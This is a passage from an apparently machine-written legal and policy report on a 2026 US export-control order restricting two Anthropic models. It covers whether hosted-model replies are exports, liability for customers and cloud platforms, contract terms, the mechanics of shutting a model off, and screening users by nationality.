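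The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) deals with the case closest to a hosted model. A company had asked about an online store where customers use a program on the store's server instead of downloading it. The bureau found no export of software, because the foreign user sends in data and gets processed data back. This also fairly describes Claude, whose users send a prompt and get a reply.

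These opinions are good evidence of how the bureau understood its own rules, and companies have relied on them for years. But they are a weaker defence for Anthropic than they first appear, because the bureau warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations, and the facts here are different. The customers in that case ran their own programs on their own data, and the provider could not see what they did. A hosted model is the provider's own product, and much of the substance of a reply comes from the model rather than the customer.

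The 2014 opinion also includes the qualification that "there may be export of technology in this context", which matters more for AI than it did for online stores. The National Law Review warned that cloud companies might export technology without sending any software. The bureau's examples from 2009 included manuals, instructions and consulting. A consultant's advice can be an export, and a model does roughly what a consultant does when it explains to an engineer how to do something difficult.

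### The government's best arguments

The department's strongest argument is that some replies are themselves controlled technology. Export law defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. Rozenshtein suggests that a reply could qualify if it helps somebody build or use an item the rules already control, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. This argument avoids the difficulty over "release", because the user receives the reply.

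This could work for instructions for a controlled hacking tool, but not for the spreadsheet formula or nearly anything else that people ask a chatbot for. The letter also took a different approach by naming the two models, and Mayer Brown notes that it did not identify any controlled items that the models were needed to develop or use. The Harvard Law Review adds that until someone asks for a dangerous reply, a user has only potential access to the technology, which the bureau has said is not a release.

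Because only some replies are dangerous, Rozenshtein thinks the government could justify a ban on all foreign use only by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those replies. The legal question therefore depends partly on how serious Amazon's bypass was. The argument is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, since Mythos 5 had no cybersecurity safeguards and its users had access precisely because they wanted help finding software flaws. For Fable 5, the public evidence about the bypass is weak support for cutting off hundreds of millions of people.

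The department could also point to distillation, in which someone trains one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way, so the company would find it awkward to dismiss the risk. But the Harvard Law Review points out that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with a lot of effort, yet the bureau still excludes object code from the deemed-export rule. Distillation also produces a different model that behaves similarly, without recovering the original weights. At most, the argument seems to justify treating a large extraction campaign as a release, which would not cover someone who asks ten questions a day.

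Anthropic had another possible defence, an exception for software that has been widely disseminated. The Harvard Law Review describes this defence as plausible, but it seems to conflict with the rest of the company's case. If users never receive the model, it is hard to see how Anthropic has disseminated it to them.

Under the existing rules, ordinary use of a hosted model is probably not an export, although particular replies might be. A narrower order based on section 744.6 of the rules would have been easier to defend. That section restricts what Americans may do for certain weapons programmes. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in 2009 that it can cover a cloud service even when nothing is exported, if the provider knows that the service will directly assist such a programme. According to the bureau's overview of the rules, the section now also covers support for certain military-intelligence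 users. The department could therefore have used it to cut off a Russian intelligence unit's Claude account without having to show that a reply is a release, but the section would not have justified cutting off every user in Denmark.

### People who handle the weights

The position is different for Anthropic engineers who work with the weights directly. A foreign engineer who can open and copy the weights has probably received technology in the sense of the deemed-export rule, because the weights are in effect the model itself. Rozenshtein calls them "the cleanest fit" for export controls. Some doubt remains because weights are numbers that a computer runs and no human can read, which makes them somewhat like object code. A lawyer for a foreign engineer might well make that argument.

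If the weights are an item under the bureau's jurisdiction, copying them to a data centre in Germany is an export in the ordinary sense, because the file leaves the country. In 2014 the bureau made the same distinction for online stores. Placing the software on a foreign server could require authorisation, but a foreign customer's later use of it there was not a re-export.

An order covering only the weights would have had a firmer legal basis, but it would have missed the users officials were worried about. It would have let every Fable 5 subscriber keep access while barring some of Anthropic's own researchers. Rozenshtein warns that these might include the people needed to fix the bypass. For this purpose, a foreign recruiter at Anthropic who only uses the chatbot is in the same position as any other user, although the letter treated her like the engineer.

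Lutnick partly dealt with this on 26 June, when he let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. According to Mayer Brown, his second letter did not exempt anyone from the licence requirement for Fable 5. The two products share an underlying model, so an engineer could apparently work on it as Mythos 5 without a licence but need one to work on it as Fable 5. The second letter, as quoted by Axios, also lifted the requirement for "deemed exports and reexports" to the listed organisations, so the department still held that access to the model could be an export.

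### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill that would remove most of the doubt. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate "remote access" as well as exports, re-exports and transfers. The House text defines this as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network, from somewhere other than the item's location (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*). The definition applies only where the Commerce Secretary has determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

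With that power, the department would no longer have to show that a prompt and a reply release anything. The definition depends on the distance between the user and the item, so it would apply to a foreign student in Boston using a server in Virginia as well as to a user abroad. The department would have to keep congressional committees informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval. It would still have to show that the model is an item under its jurisdiction, a claim that Mayer Brown considers new in itself.

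The bill had not become law when Lutnick sent his letter. It went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed it there in August 2026. David McCormick introduced a Senate version in December 2025, which went to the same committee, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*.

Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought the department lacked this power. That reading is reasonable, but a court might give it little weight, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has. Two House members seem to have understood current law the same way when they introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June. They argued that existing controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China but do not adequately deal with renting them through the cloud, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China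 AI Loophole* (2026). That bill is about computing power rather than models, and it would only let cloud companies report suspicious customers voluntarily.

### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit

On 18 June, House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions about the order. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked whether the department had gone through the interagency process and given public notice before treating the models as an emerging technology. They also asked for the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding and the tests behind it. Finally, they asked whether rival models had the same abilities, what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted, and who would decide.

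They did not ask directly whether a reply to a prompt is an export. But a full answer to the questions they did ask would have shown whether the department had followed the statute's two stages, and whether it had a standard that another developer could apply to its own model. They asked for a response by 26 June, but none is publicly known. Kessler touched on some of the same points when testifying in July.

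Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, used Fable 5 to build and run its platform. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled, and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its replies are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some other trade restrictions.

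Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued and 18 days after his first letter, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned. One of Legion's lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said that without clear rules every company building on American AI faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". No court ruled on the department's theory, and the outcome does not prevent the department from sending a similar letter to another developer. That company would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether to risk criminal penalties on an untested legal argument.

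## What customers, cloud platforms and testers must do when the developer is restricted

Lutnick addressed the June letter to Dario Amodei and, according to News Times, threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply. No public account mentions a similar letter to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or to the banks, software companies and testers that used the two models. They therefore did not have to apply for a licence. They could still have broken the law by helping Anthropic to break it, or by going on with a transaction they knew to be unlawful, and they had signed contracts with export clauses of their own. (All of their legal duties depend on the department's disputed view that using a hosted model can be an export.)

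### Whom the letter bound

Lutnick sent a confidential letter to one company, but the section he cited also allowed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to amend the regulations or publish a notification in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices. A published notice could have covered every company that handled the models. Bloomberg published the letter's text on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review. Two days later, the four House members who questioned the order were still relying on "publicly available accounts and discussions with relevant experts", as they wrote in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

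The individual letter is most naturally read as requiring a licence only from the company Lutnick had informed. If AWS had copied Fable 5 to a server in Frankfurt on its own initiative, AWS would have been the exporter, and it would have had no notice that it needed a licence. It would have needed one only under some other rule. For example, the same section forbids anyone, with or without a letter, to export an item knowing that it is meant for Russian military intelligence.

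### Liability for someone else's violation

Two provisions extend the export rules to people who have received no letter. Under BIS's *Part 764*, nobody may "cause or aid, abet, counsel, command, induce, procure, permit, or approve" a forbidden act. General Prohibition Ten, in BIS's *Part 736* as it stood in April 2026, forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, use or "otherwise service" an item while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. This prohibition also applies to foreigners. BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported*, an old rule on goods that may have reached Libya illegally, specifies that "no person" includes "a non-U.S. Third Party".

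Suppose Anthropic had ignored the letter and kept Fable 5 running for a shipping company in Copenhagen. Anthropic would have broken the licence requirement. If the shipping company had read the news and kept sending prompts, it would have been using an item with knowledge of a violation. A cloud platform that knowingly processed those prompts would have been servicing the item, and arguably also aiding the violation.

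Both provisions apply only if someone commits a violation. In June there was hardly any violation to assist, because Anthropic shut the models down the same evening. Cisco and Dragos were not at risk for keeping Mythos Preview either, because the licence requirement most likely did not cover it.

General Prohibition Ten is also awkward to apply to a hosted model. If a dealer smuggles a chip to China, the prohibition covers that chip but not an identical one in Ohio. But a single copy of a model can serve users in both Denmark and Ohio from one server. Read literally, the rule could bar every American who knew about an unlawful reply to a user in Denmark from using the model. The bureau would probably not enforce the rule that way, but a cautious company lawyer would want the bureau to say so.

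A customer can have "knowledge" in this sense without receiving a letter. The wording of General Prohibition Ten supports this reading, because its last part forbids relying on a licence "after notice to you" that the government has suspended it. The drafters therefore required notice where they wanted it. Anthropic's public statement of 12 June named both models and the people the order covered, and a company that had read it could hardly claim later that it did not know about the restriction.

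A customer can know about the restriction without knowing that it is being violated. If Fable 5 had still worked in Copenhagen on Monday morning, a customer there might reasonably have assumed that Anthropic had obtained a licence. To judge its own position, a customer needs to know which models and people the order covers, when it took effect, and whether the government has licensed any supply. Anthropic's statement covered most of this, but customers had no official source until the order's text leaked.

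The bureau has been much more open about chips. When it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also published guidance on Huawei's Ascend processors. According to Crowell & Moring, the guidance names the 910B, 910C and 910D and presumes that dealing in them violates General Prohibition Ten. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* adds that foreign companies acting against these policies may be put on the Entity List, the bureau's public list of restricted organisations, even if they have not violated the rules. A buyer in Malaysia can therefore see which chips are covered and what it risks by dealing in them. A similar public notice about Fable 5 would have done more to bind Anthropic's customers than any threat in a private letter.

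Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules, or wilfully helps someone else break them, faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The bureau can also impose civil fines or bar a company from exporting, and an export ban could hurt a global cloud business more than a fine. The text on causing or aiding a violation does not mention knowledge, so a platform should not assume that ignorance would protect it from a civil case.

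Third parties, however, have no duty to report a violation, though anyone who learns of one "may notify" the bureau. Companies have a stronger reason to report their own violations, because the bureau treats voluntary disclosure as a mitigating factor and a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation as an aggravating one.

### What the contracts add

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer may not "export or provide access to the Services" to people, places or uses where US law prohibits it. This clause puts the duty on the customer but, like the order, it depends on whether answering a prompt from abroad is an export. If it is not, a customer who allows a prompt from Copenhagen has not breached the clause.

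Anthropic's right to suspend customers is stronger. It can cut off any part of the service as soon as it "reasonably believes" that the law prohibits supplying that part, even if it is wrong about the law. It accepts no liability for customers' losses. The August 2025 version for Bedrock customers has the same clauses.

AWS's customer agreement gives it even wider powers (AWS, 2026). AWS normally gives 12 months' notice before discontinuing an important function, but not when it has to comply with the law. It can suspend a customer immediately if the customer's use could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. It can also end the agreement at once "in order to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities", so a phone call from an official could be enough. Anthropic's standard terms have no equivalent, although Anthropic cut off SK Telecom immediately after the White House asked.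 SK Telecom's terms for joining Project Glasswing are not public and may have allowed this.

A flow-down clause makes a customer pass a duty on to the next company in the chain. Anthropic's terms include one for accuracy, which requires customers to warn their own users that the model's factual claims may be false. Under the export terms, a customer must not give access to anyone the law excludes, but it does not have to put that ban in its own contracts or tell its users about it. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces stricter terms from Cohere, another developer on Bedrock. They require a customer to report a user's breach to Cohere immediately and follow its instructions, which may include cutting that user off.

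Contracts can also exclude customers that an order does not cover. Anthropic refuses to serve companies more than 50% owned by businesses based in countries it does not support, such as China, wherever those companies operate (Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*). A Chinese group's subsidiary incorporated in Delaware is not a foreign person under the export rules, so the June order did not bar it, but Anthropic's policy did.

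### The duties of each party

| Party | Duty in export law | Duty in contract | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Not to aid a supply the developer may not make, or knowingly service it | Its terms with the developer are unpublished; it can suspend its own customers | Copies already on its servers, and its own foreign engineers |
| Business customer with foreign staff | Not to use the model, or pass on access, knowing of a violation | Not to give access to anyone the law excludes | Staff whose nationality no system checks |
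| Software vendor | The same, for requests its product sends | Responsible for its users; on AWS, must suspend a user it knows to be in breach | End customers who do not know which model they are using |
| Reseller | Not to sell or arrange a supply it knows to be unlawful | No resale without approval | Buyers from unapproved resellers |
| Early tester | The same as a business customer, for models the order covers | Special terms, mostly unpublished | Versions the order does not name |

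A cloud platform's position depends largely on who sells the model. AWS runs Claude on Bedrock, but its legal page describes the models as "sold by Anthropic", and the customer accepts Anthropic's terms directly. Anthropic (2024) used the same arrangement for customers on Google's platform. When Anthropic is the seller, it is easier to treat a reply from Bedrock as Anthropic's own supply, carried out with AWS's help, and so to hold AWS liable for aiding it. By contrast, AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock, so a government that wanted them removed would have to write to AWS.

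Giving the model to AWS does not require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not count a transfer of software or technology between two people in the United States as an export if the recipient is not a foreign person. But AWS staff operate the accounts that hold the models, and some of them are presumably foreign. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading of the June letter, foreign employees who maintain AI infrastructure could trigger a licence requirement. The letter mentioned Anthropic's foreign employees, but an AWS engineer with access to the same weights would be receiving them from AWS, which did not receive a letter.

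Four days after the order, AWS changed its service terms so that it can give Anthropic metadata from requests to Anthropic's models, according to the terms tracker ConductAtlas (2026). Anthropic's older Bedrock terms gave it usage data, such as volumes and alerts about harmful content, but not the content itself. It is unclear whether the order prompted the change. Metadata might show which account sent a request, but not normally the nationality of the person typing.

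A business customer's main legal risk comes from the logins it gives its staff. The bureau's rules treat passing on passwords and similar access information like passing on the technology itself, if the person knows that this will result in an unlicensed release. If an American employer gives a foreign engineer a login to a restricted model, the rule would apply only if the model's replies count as a "release". It applies much more clearly if the login gives access to stored model weights.

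Software vendors deal more directly with users, though they are further removed from the letter. AWS holds vendors responsible for everything their users do and requires them to suspend a user's access immediately if they learn of a breach. Many vendors pass the terms on by reference. Hyland's *Third Party* (2026), a page of additional terms from a business software company, refers customers to AWS's service terms and to those of whichever developer's model they use. But a hospital clerk using the software is unlikely to have followed those links, and the vendor may know her only as one of 3,000 licensed users.

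A reseller may have very little to do with the model itself. Carahsoft, which sells technology to US government agencies, takes their orders for Claude, but Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for those sales are an agreement between Anthropic and the agency, so Anthropic can cut off the agency without Carahsoft's help. Anthropic and AWS both forbid unapproved resale. Someone who buys ten accounts and sells access to strangers is already in breach, and Anthropic will not know who the strangers are, so it cannot apply a restriction based on nationality to them.

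Early testers had the fewest legal duties. They had the same duties as any other customer for Mythos 5, and no new ones for Mythos Preview. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, as quoted by Axios, covered the approved organisations' "foreign national employees". The quoted sentence does not mention contractors, whom security teams often rely on, so a tester with contract staff would have had to ask the department about them or keep them away from the model.

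### What may still pass between them

Ordinary contact stayed lawful, including help in moving away from Fable 5. General Prohibition Ten would apply, for example, if an engineer helped a customer in Copenhagen keep a restricted model running and both knew that the supply was unlicensed.

Customers could also keep the replies they already had. Anthropic's terms give customers ownership of these replies, and the June letter restricted the models rather than earlier replies. If Mythos 5 gave a tester a list of software flaws on 11 June, the tester could still use it on 13 June. Sending a reply abroad might have needed a licence if it contained controlled technology, but that was also true before the letter.

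Test findings are harder because it matters who sends them to whom. An American tester can send its results to Anthropic's American staff without exporting anything. A foreign tester can send a report into the United States, but an Anthropic engineer who replies with details of how the model works may be releasing technology to a foreign person. The export rules don't cover findings that researchers intend to publish without restriction, but can cover findings they keep confidential. This is awkward for safety work, because a foreign tester who found a dangerous bypass would want to discuss it privately with the developer before anyone published it, and the rules may cover that discussion.

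The reported text of the June letter did not stop anyone from telling Anthropic about a failure of its safeguards, but Anthropic's standard terms don't require it. Customers must report a compromised account, but they give feedback on the service at their "sole discretion". Since Anthropic needed to understand Amazon's bypass to fix it, a future order should state that such reports, and the developer's replies, need no licence.

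A developer applying for a licence, such as Anthropic, may ask its customers who uses the model and for what. The ban on false statements to the government covers those made "indirectly through any other person", so a customer that gives the developer a false answer could itself be liable. The customer must also correct its answer in writing if it later becomes untrue.

### Amazon's several roles

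Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, a host and tester of its models, and the source of the complaint. Each role gave it different information. The researchers knew how the bypass worked, AWS knew which accounts were using the model, and Andy Jassy, the chief executive, knew from his conversation with officials on 11 June that the White House was interested in the bypass.

If the model had remained available after the order, Amazon would have found it harder than most companies to claim ignorance. The knowledge rule does not let a company deliberately avoid facts, so keeping the AWS lawyers away from the researchers would not have been a safe defence. But Jassy's conversation took place a day before the letter, and knowing about a security flaw is different from knowing that somebody has broken a licence requirement.

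Anthropic's standard terms would probably not have stopped Amazon from going to the government. Under those terms, a customer owns its prompts and the replies, and both count as the customer's confidential information. Amazon could therefore have shown officials its test results, though not confidential details Anthropic had shared with it. Amazon's researchers may have worked under stricter special terms.

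Amazon stood to lose from a shutdown as an investor and host, but it also sells access to competing models on Bedrock and might have kept some of the customers who had to switch. There is no public evidence that either interest influenced Jassy. Still, an authority that acts on a report from a company in this position should ask someone else to repeat the tests, and should send the company separate instructions for its role as host.

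### A bank with foreign engineers

A bank in Charlotte, North Carolina, has built an internal coding assistant that sends requests to Fable 5 on Bedrock through one shared AWS account. Most of the bank's engineers are American, but some are Indian citizens on work visas and others are Canadians in its Toronto office. On the evening of 12 June, the requests begin to fail, and the assistant switches automatically to Claude Opus 4.8.

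The bank has received no letter and needs no licence, and it cannot use the model unlawfully while the model is off. A problem would arise if one AWS region were still serving the model on Saturday. Replies to the Americans in Charlotte would be fine. On the department's theory, the same replies to the Indian engineers or to staff in Toronto would need a licence, and anyone at the bank who had read Anthropic's statement would have reason to suspect that there wasn't one. AWS would see only the shared account. The bank is the only company in the chain that could tell the engineers apart, because they log in to the assistant under their own names.

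The bank's safest step is to block the model for everyone. AWS lets customers call Bedrock models without extra setup unless their own access policies prevent it, so the bank has to write that policy itself. Blocking only the foreign engineers would let everyone else keep using the model, but the bank would need an accurate record of everyone's citizenship and residence status, including contractors'.

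An engineer in Toronto might then ask a colleague in Charlotte to run her prompts and email her the answers. The bank should forbid this. The rules prohibit any action taken "with intent to evade" them, and her email to the colleague would be good evidence of intent. The bank could reasonably argue that she received only some code and never used the model, but it shouldn't rely on that argument when the penalties include prison. The engineers in Toronto can keep working with code that Fable 5 wrote before the order.

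Greenberg Traurig's June advice to clients applies well to this bank. The firm told companies to identify which users, business units and countries had had access to a suspended model, and whether any vendor could keep sending requests to it unless the company intervened. It also warned them to check a replacement model against customer commitments, data rules and industry regulations before switching. The bank's assistant had already switched models on Friday evening, before anyone could make those checks.

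Baker McKenzie advised companies to plan for losing access to a model and, where feasible, to spread their work across several, though it acknowledged that this could be costly and inefficient. It also suggested identifying which American employees could lawfully keep using a restricted model, in case the developer could offer it only to them. A bank that already had a list of those employees could accept such an offer within a day.

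The bank could lift its block after 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls. In a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he wrote that nobody needed a licence for "the Mythos or Fable models" any longer. If the bank forgot to lift its block, its engineers would still be without the model in July.

### What the shutdown cost customers

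The public evidence of disruption is mostly opinion from executives and advisers. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a security adviser and former White House official, said companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and the halt cut this work short. More than a hundred technology and security executives complained to the government that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Neither she nor the executives gave figures for delayed repairs or lost revenue. Companies that still had Mythos Preview presumably lost less.

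Gloster also warned that a blunt restriction could divide teams with foreign members and "push workarounds into less transparent channels". For example, if the engineer in Toronto can't persuade her colleague to help, she may paste the bank's code into another company's chatbot, where the bank has no record of it.

The customers were unlikely to get their money back, because Anthropic excludes liability for suspensions and AWS excludes it for unavailable services. Legion LegalTech sued the government instead.

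## Switching off access and screening users

Anthropic cut off its customers on the evening of 12 June, within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. It wrote that it had to "abruptly disable" both models for everyone. A shutdown involves changes to several systems, some of which belong to other companies, and missing one can leave the model accessible.

### Keys, names and routing

A hosted model is easiest to stop at the servers that run it. If the operator removes the model from those servers, or sets them to refuse every request for it, no login or key will give access to it. An operator with good control of its own systems could probably do this within minutes. Changing accounts one at a time is slower and more error-prone, but it is necessary when a restriction bars only some users.

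An API key is a long password that a program sends with each request. The company that issued it can cancel it almost at once. But one key usually opens every model the customer may use, so cancelling keys in June would also have cut customers off from Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. To restrict a single model, the company instead changes what each key permits. If it misses a key, every person and program using that key can still reach the model, including programs that run overnight with nobody logged in.

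The operator also has to remove the model's name from its catalogue and redirect any alias. This is also quick if the operator knows all the names. An operator that blocked Fable 5 but forgot Mythos 5 would have left the same underlying model running with fewer safeguards. Greenberg Traurig warned customers not to assume that only connections with "Mythos" in the name were affected, and told them to check their testing systems as well as live ones. Testing systems are easy to forget because no customer depends on them.

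Many software vendors use a router, a program that picks a model for each request according to price, difficulty or availability. When a model is switched off, the router usually moves to the next one on its list, and the user may not notice. This is a problem for enforcement when the router has two routes to the same model, because it may try a cloud platform's copy if the developer refuses a request. The vendor can correct the router's settings in an hour or so if it runs the software itself, but updating software on customers' own machines could take weeks. An uncorrected setting has no effect while every copy is off, but the router will start using the restricted model again as soon as one copy comes back.

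Anthropic avoids part of this confusion by notifying users whenever Fable 5's safeguards pass a request to Opus 4.8. A vendor could give the same notice after a shutdown, so a bank's staff would at least know that a different model was checking their code.

Microsoft's GitHub offers Claude in Copilot, its coding assistant. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot on the day of Anthropic's announcement and left the other Claude models on. By contrast, it gave a month's notice of a routine retirement, announcing on 31 July that it would retire six other models on 1 September and suggesting a replacement for each. Individual subscribers on annual plans kept one of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.6. That exception is reasonable for an ageing product, but a similar one would defeat a government restriction unless the authority had agreed to it.

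### Cloud copies, staff and weights

Cloud platforms have to switch off the copies they run. Anthropic has no access to the AWS accounts that hold Claude for Bedrock, so when an order arrives it has to ask AWS to act, and AWS has to make the change in every region where it serves the model. This might take only hours if the two companies have agreed on a procedure and someone is on duty. If AWS misses a region, the full model stays in service there and Anthropic cannot stop it.

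Switching off the service does not delete the platform's copy of the model either. A platform that expects the government to relent has good reason to keep its copy so that it can restore the service sooner.

A developer's own staff may reach a model through internal tools and test runs that bypass the customer systems, so the security team has to close these routes separately. Cancelling a login is quick, but when an order bars only foreign persons, the company first has to find out who they are. This is easier for staff than for customers, because American employers must already check each new employee's right to work, and employees state on the standard form whether they are citizens or permanent residents. Contractors are harder to check, because another company may hold their records. Failing to cut off staff or contractors covered by the order could be worse than leaving a customer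 with access to a chatbot, because some of them can copy the model's weights.

Copies of the weights also build up during ordinary work. These may include backups, versions saved during training, and copies for research teams or outside testers. Whoever holds each copy has to lock or delete it. Deleting a copy is fast, but finding every copy could take days or weeks. Anyone who obtains a forgotten copy and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer.

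Models derived from the restricted one also need attention. A hosted model that a customer has fine-tuned, or trained further on their own examples, usually stays on the operator's servers. The operator can switch it off as quickly as the original, but has to remember that it exists under another name. A distilled model, which is trained on the original's answers, runs wherever the person who trained it chooses. Only that person, or a company hosting it for them, can switch it off, and an order that names only the original does not clearly oblige them to do so.

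### What nobody can take back

An operator can easily undo most of a shutdown. Anthropic restored both models to its own services on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls. If it had instead deleted every copy of the weights on 12 June, it would have had to train the model again to restore access after Lutnick changed his mind 18 days later. An authority that acts on early evidence should therefore order a suspension first, with the weights locked away, and consider deletion only once it has established the facts.

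The government also cannot undo some effects of past access. It can order a company to delete downloaded weights, but it cannot be sure that nobody made another copy. A distilled model keeps what it learned even if the original disappears. Customers keep the replies they have saved in emails, reports and code.

Most saved replies are harmless, but a list of unrepaired software flaws remains useful to an attacker until someone fixes them, even if the model that found them is shut down. A shutdown does the most good before people have collected much from the model. This is a reason to act fast, but acting fast leaves the authority less time to check whether the danger is real.

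### Plans for withdrawing a model

Well before the June order, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a think tank report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described how a developer could prepare to restrict a model after release. The developer could bar certain users, limit how much they use the model, remove features, forbid risky applications, or shut the model down. Shutdown could mean taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines running it, or destroying the model.

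They also pointed out that a developer might have to withdraw earlier versions if it was unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem. The same question arose with Mythos Preview in 2026.

They wanted developers to agree on fallbacks with customers in advance, especially where an interruption could endanger someone. A hospital might go back to an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They recommended putting these plans in contracts and extending them to partners that hold the model's weights and companies that supply computing power. They did not settle who should have the authority to order a shutdown, but gave Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to pause the production line, as an example of sharing it. For a hosted model, this could mean letting a cloud platform stop its copy without waiting for the developer.

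O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model once many businesses relied on it. They cited Microsoft's chatbot Tay, withdrawn after 16 hours, and Meta's science model Galactica, withdrawn after three days, both before many products depended on them. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days, but GitHub had already built it into Copilot and Anthropic had offered it to hundreds of millions of people, so a developer can no longer assume that an early withdrawal will cause little disruption.

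Their plan relies on the developer to spot trouble and act at thresholds set beforehand. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), kept the same range of measures and stressed that these measures need such thresholds, along with continuous logging and monitoring. In June, however, the government made the decision, and it had not published any threshold that Anthropic could have prepared for.

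On 30 June, Anthropic proposed part of a remedy, a common scale for rating bypasses of a model's safeguards, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to turn into a real attack and for others to find. For the worst cases, such as a bypass already in use against power grids, Anthropic promised to start countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

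A shared scale would have let both sides argue about how to score the finding, not only about each other's motives. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first criterion, since weaker models found the same flaws. But Anthropic's outline does not set a score at which a developer should withdraw a model, the issue the two sides disagreed about in June.

### What each check shows about nationality

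Barring only some users avoids much of the damage of a full shutdown, if the company can tell which users to bar. The June order depended on nationality, which online services can't establish from the information they routinely collect.

| Check | What it shows | Where it goes wrong | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Control of a mailbox, and sometimes an employer or university | Says almost nothing about nationality | Low |
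| Location | Roughly where the connection seems to come from | Passes foreign students in Boston and blocks Americans in Paris | Moderate, because it can reveal travel and habits |
| Payment details | The country of the bank and the billing address | Passes foreign residents with American cards; misses people who pay nothing | Moderate, because it ties the account to a legal name |
| Company verification | Where the company is organised | Says nothing about its employees | Low for staff, unless the company must list them |
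| Identity documents | Citizenship or immigration status, if the user has the right document | Blocks eligible people without the papers; can pass borrowed or forged ones | High |

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the order made compliance "completely impossible" for Anthropic. It pointed out that people sign up with an email address and an internet address, that nobody asks their nationality, and that users can easily disguise their location. It added that a company cannot use location to exclude a foreign-born engineer in its own San Francisco office. Knowing that she was born abroad would not be enough either, because if she has become an American citizen or has a green card, she is not a foreign person and the company has no reason to exclude her.

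It is fair to call screening hundreds of millions of users in one evening "impossible", but the word is too strong as a general claim. Banks routinely check their customers' identities, as the Bank Secrecy Act requires. R Street Institute is right that the Act does not apply to AI companies, but a developer could still introduce similar checks over several months.

Even identity documents may not show whether a user is a foreign person. An American passport proves citizenship, but many Americans do not have one. Driving licences are more common, but states also issue them to foreign residents. A foreign passport does not prove that its holder is a foreign person, because green-card holders have them too. The company would have to ask for immigration papers, and refugees would need to show different papers from permanent residents.

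A cheaper option is to ask users to declare their status. This would give the company some evidence of good faith and stop honest users who are ineligible, but not a foreign intelligence officer, the kind of user Lutnick said he was worried about.

The privacy risk is particularly high for a chatbot because people ask it about their health, marriages and legal troubles. A developer that collected passports could attach a verified name to those conversations. It could instead pay a separate company to check the documents and report only whether each user is eligible. The developer would then hold less personal information, but the checking company would have a large store of passports and immigration papers that someone could steal.

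Document checks identify the account holder, who may not be the person using the model. Anthropic could verify the bank in Charlotte without identifying the engineers who share its account. O'Brien and colleagues noted that people who use a model through another company's product are harder to identify, and that doing so requires identity checks and data sharing between companies.

### A screen for one million users

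A small error rate can affect many people. Suppose a model has one million users, 30% of them foreign persons, and a screen misses 1% of the foreign persons and wrongly blocks 2% of everyone else. It would let through 3,000 foreign persons and wrongly block 14,000 other users. These figures are invented, but the error rates would be good for a check on this scale.

| | Let in | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
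| 300,000 foreign persons | 3,000 | 297,000 |
| 700,000 other users | 686,000 | 14,000 |

A full shutdown would have blocked all 700,000 eligible users. Screening restores access for 686,000 of them but also lets 3,000 foreign persons through. That trade-off is good for most purposes, but it was risky under the June order because a licence requirement has no allowance for error and even an honest mistake could bring a civil fine. An authority that wants developers to screen users instead of shutting everyone out should say in advance what error rate it will accept.

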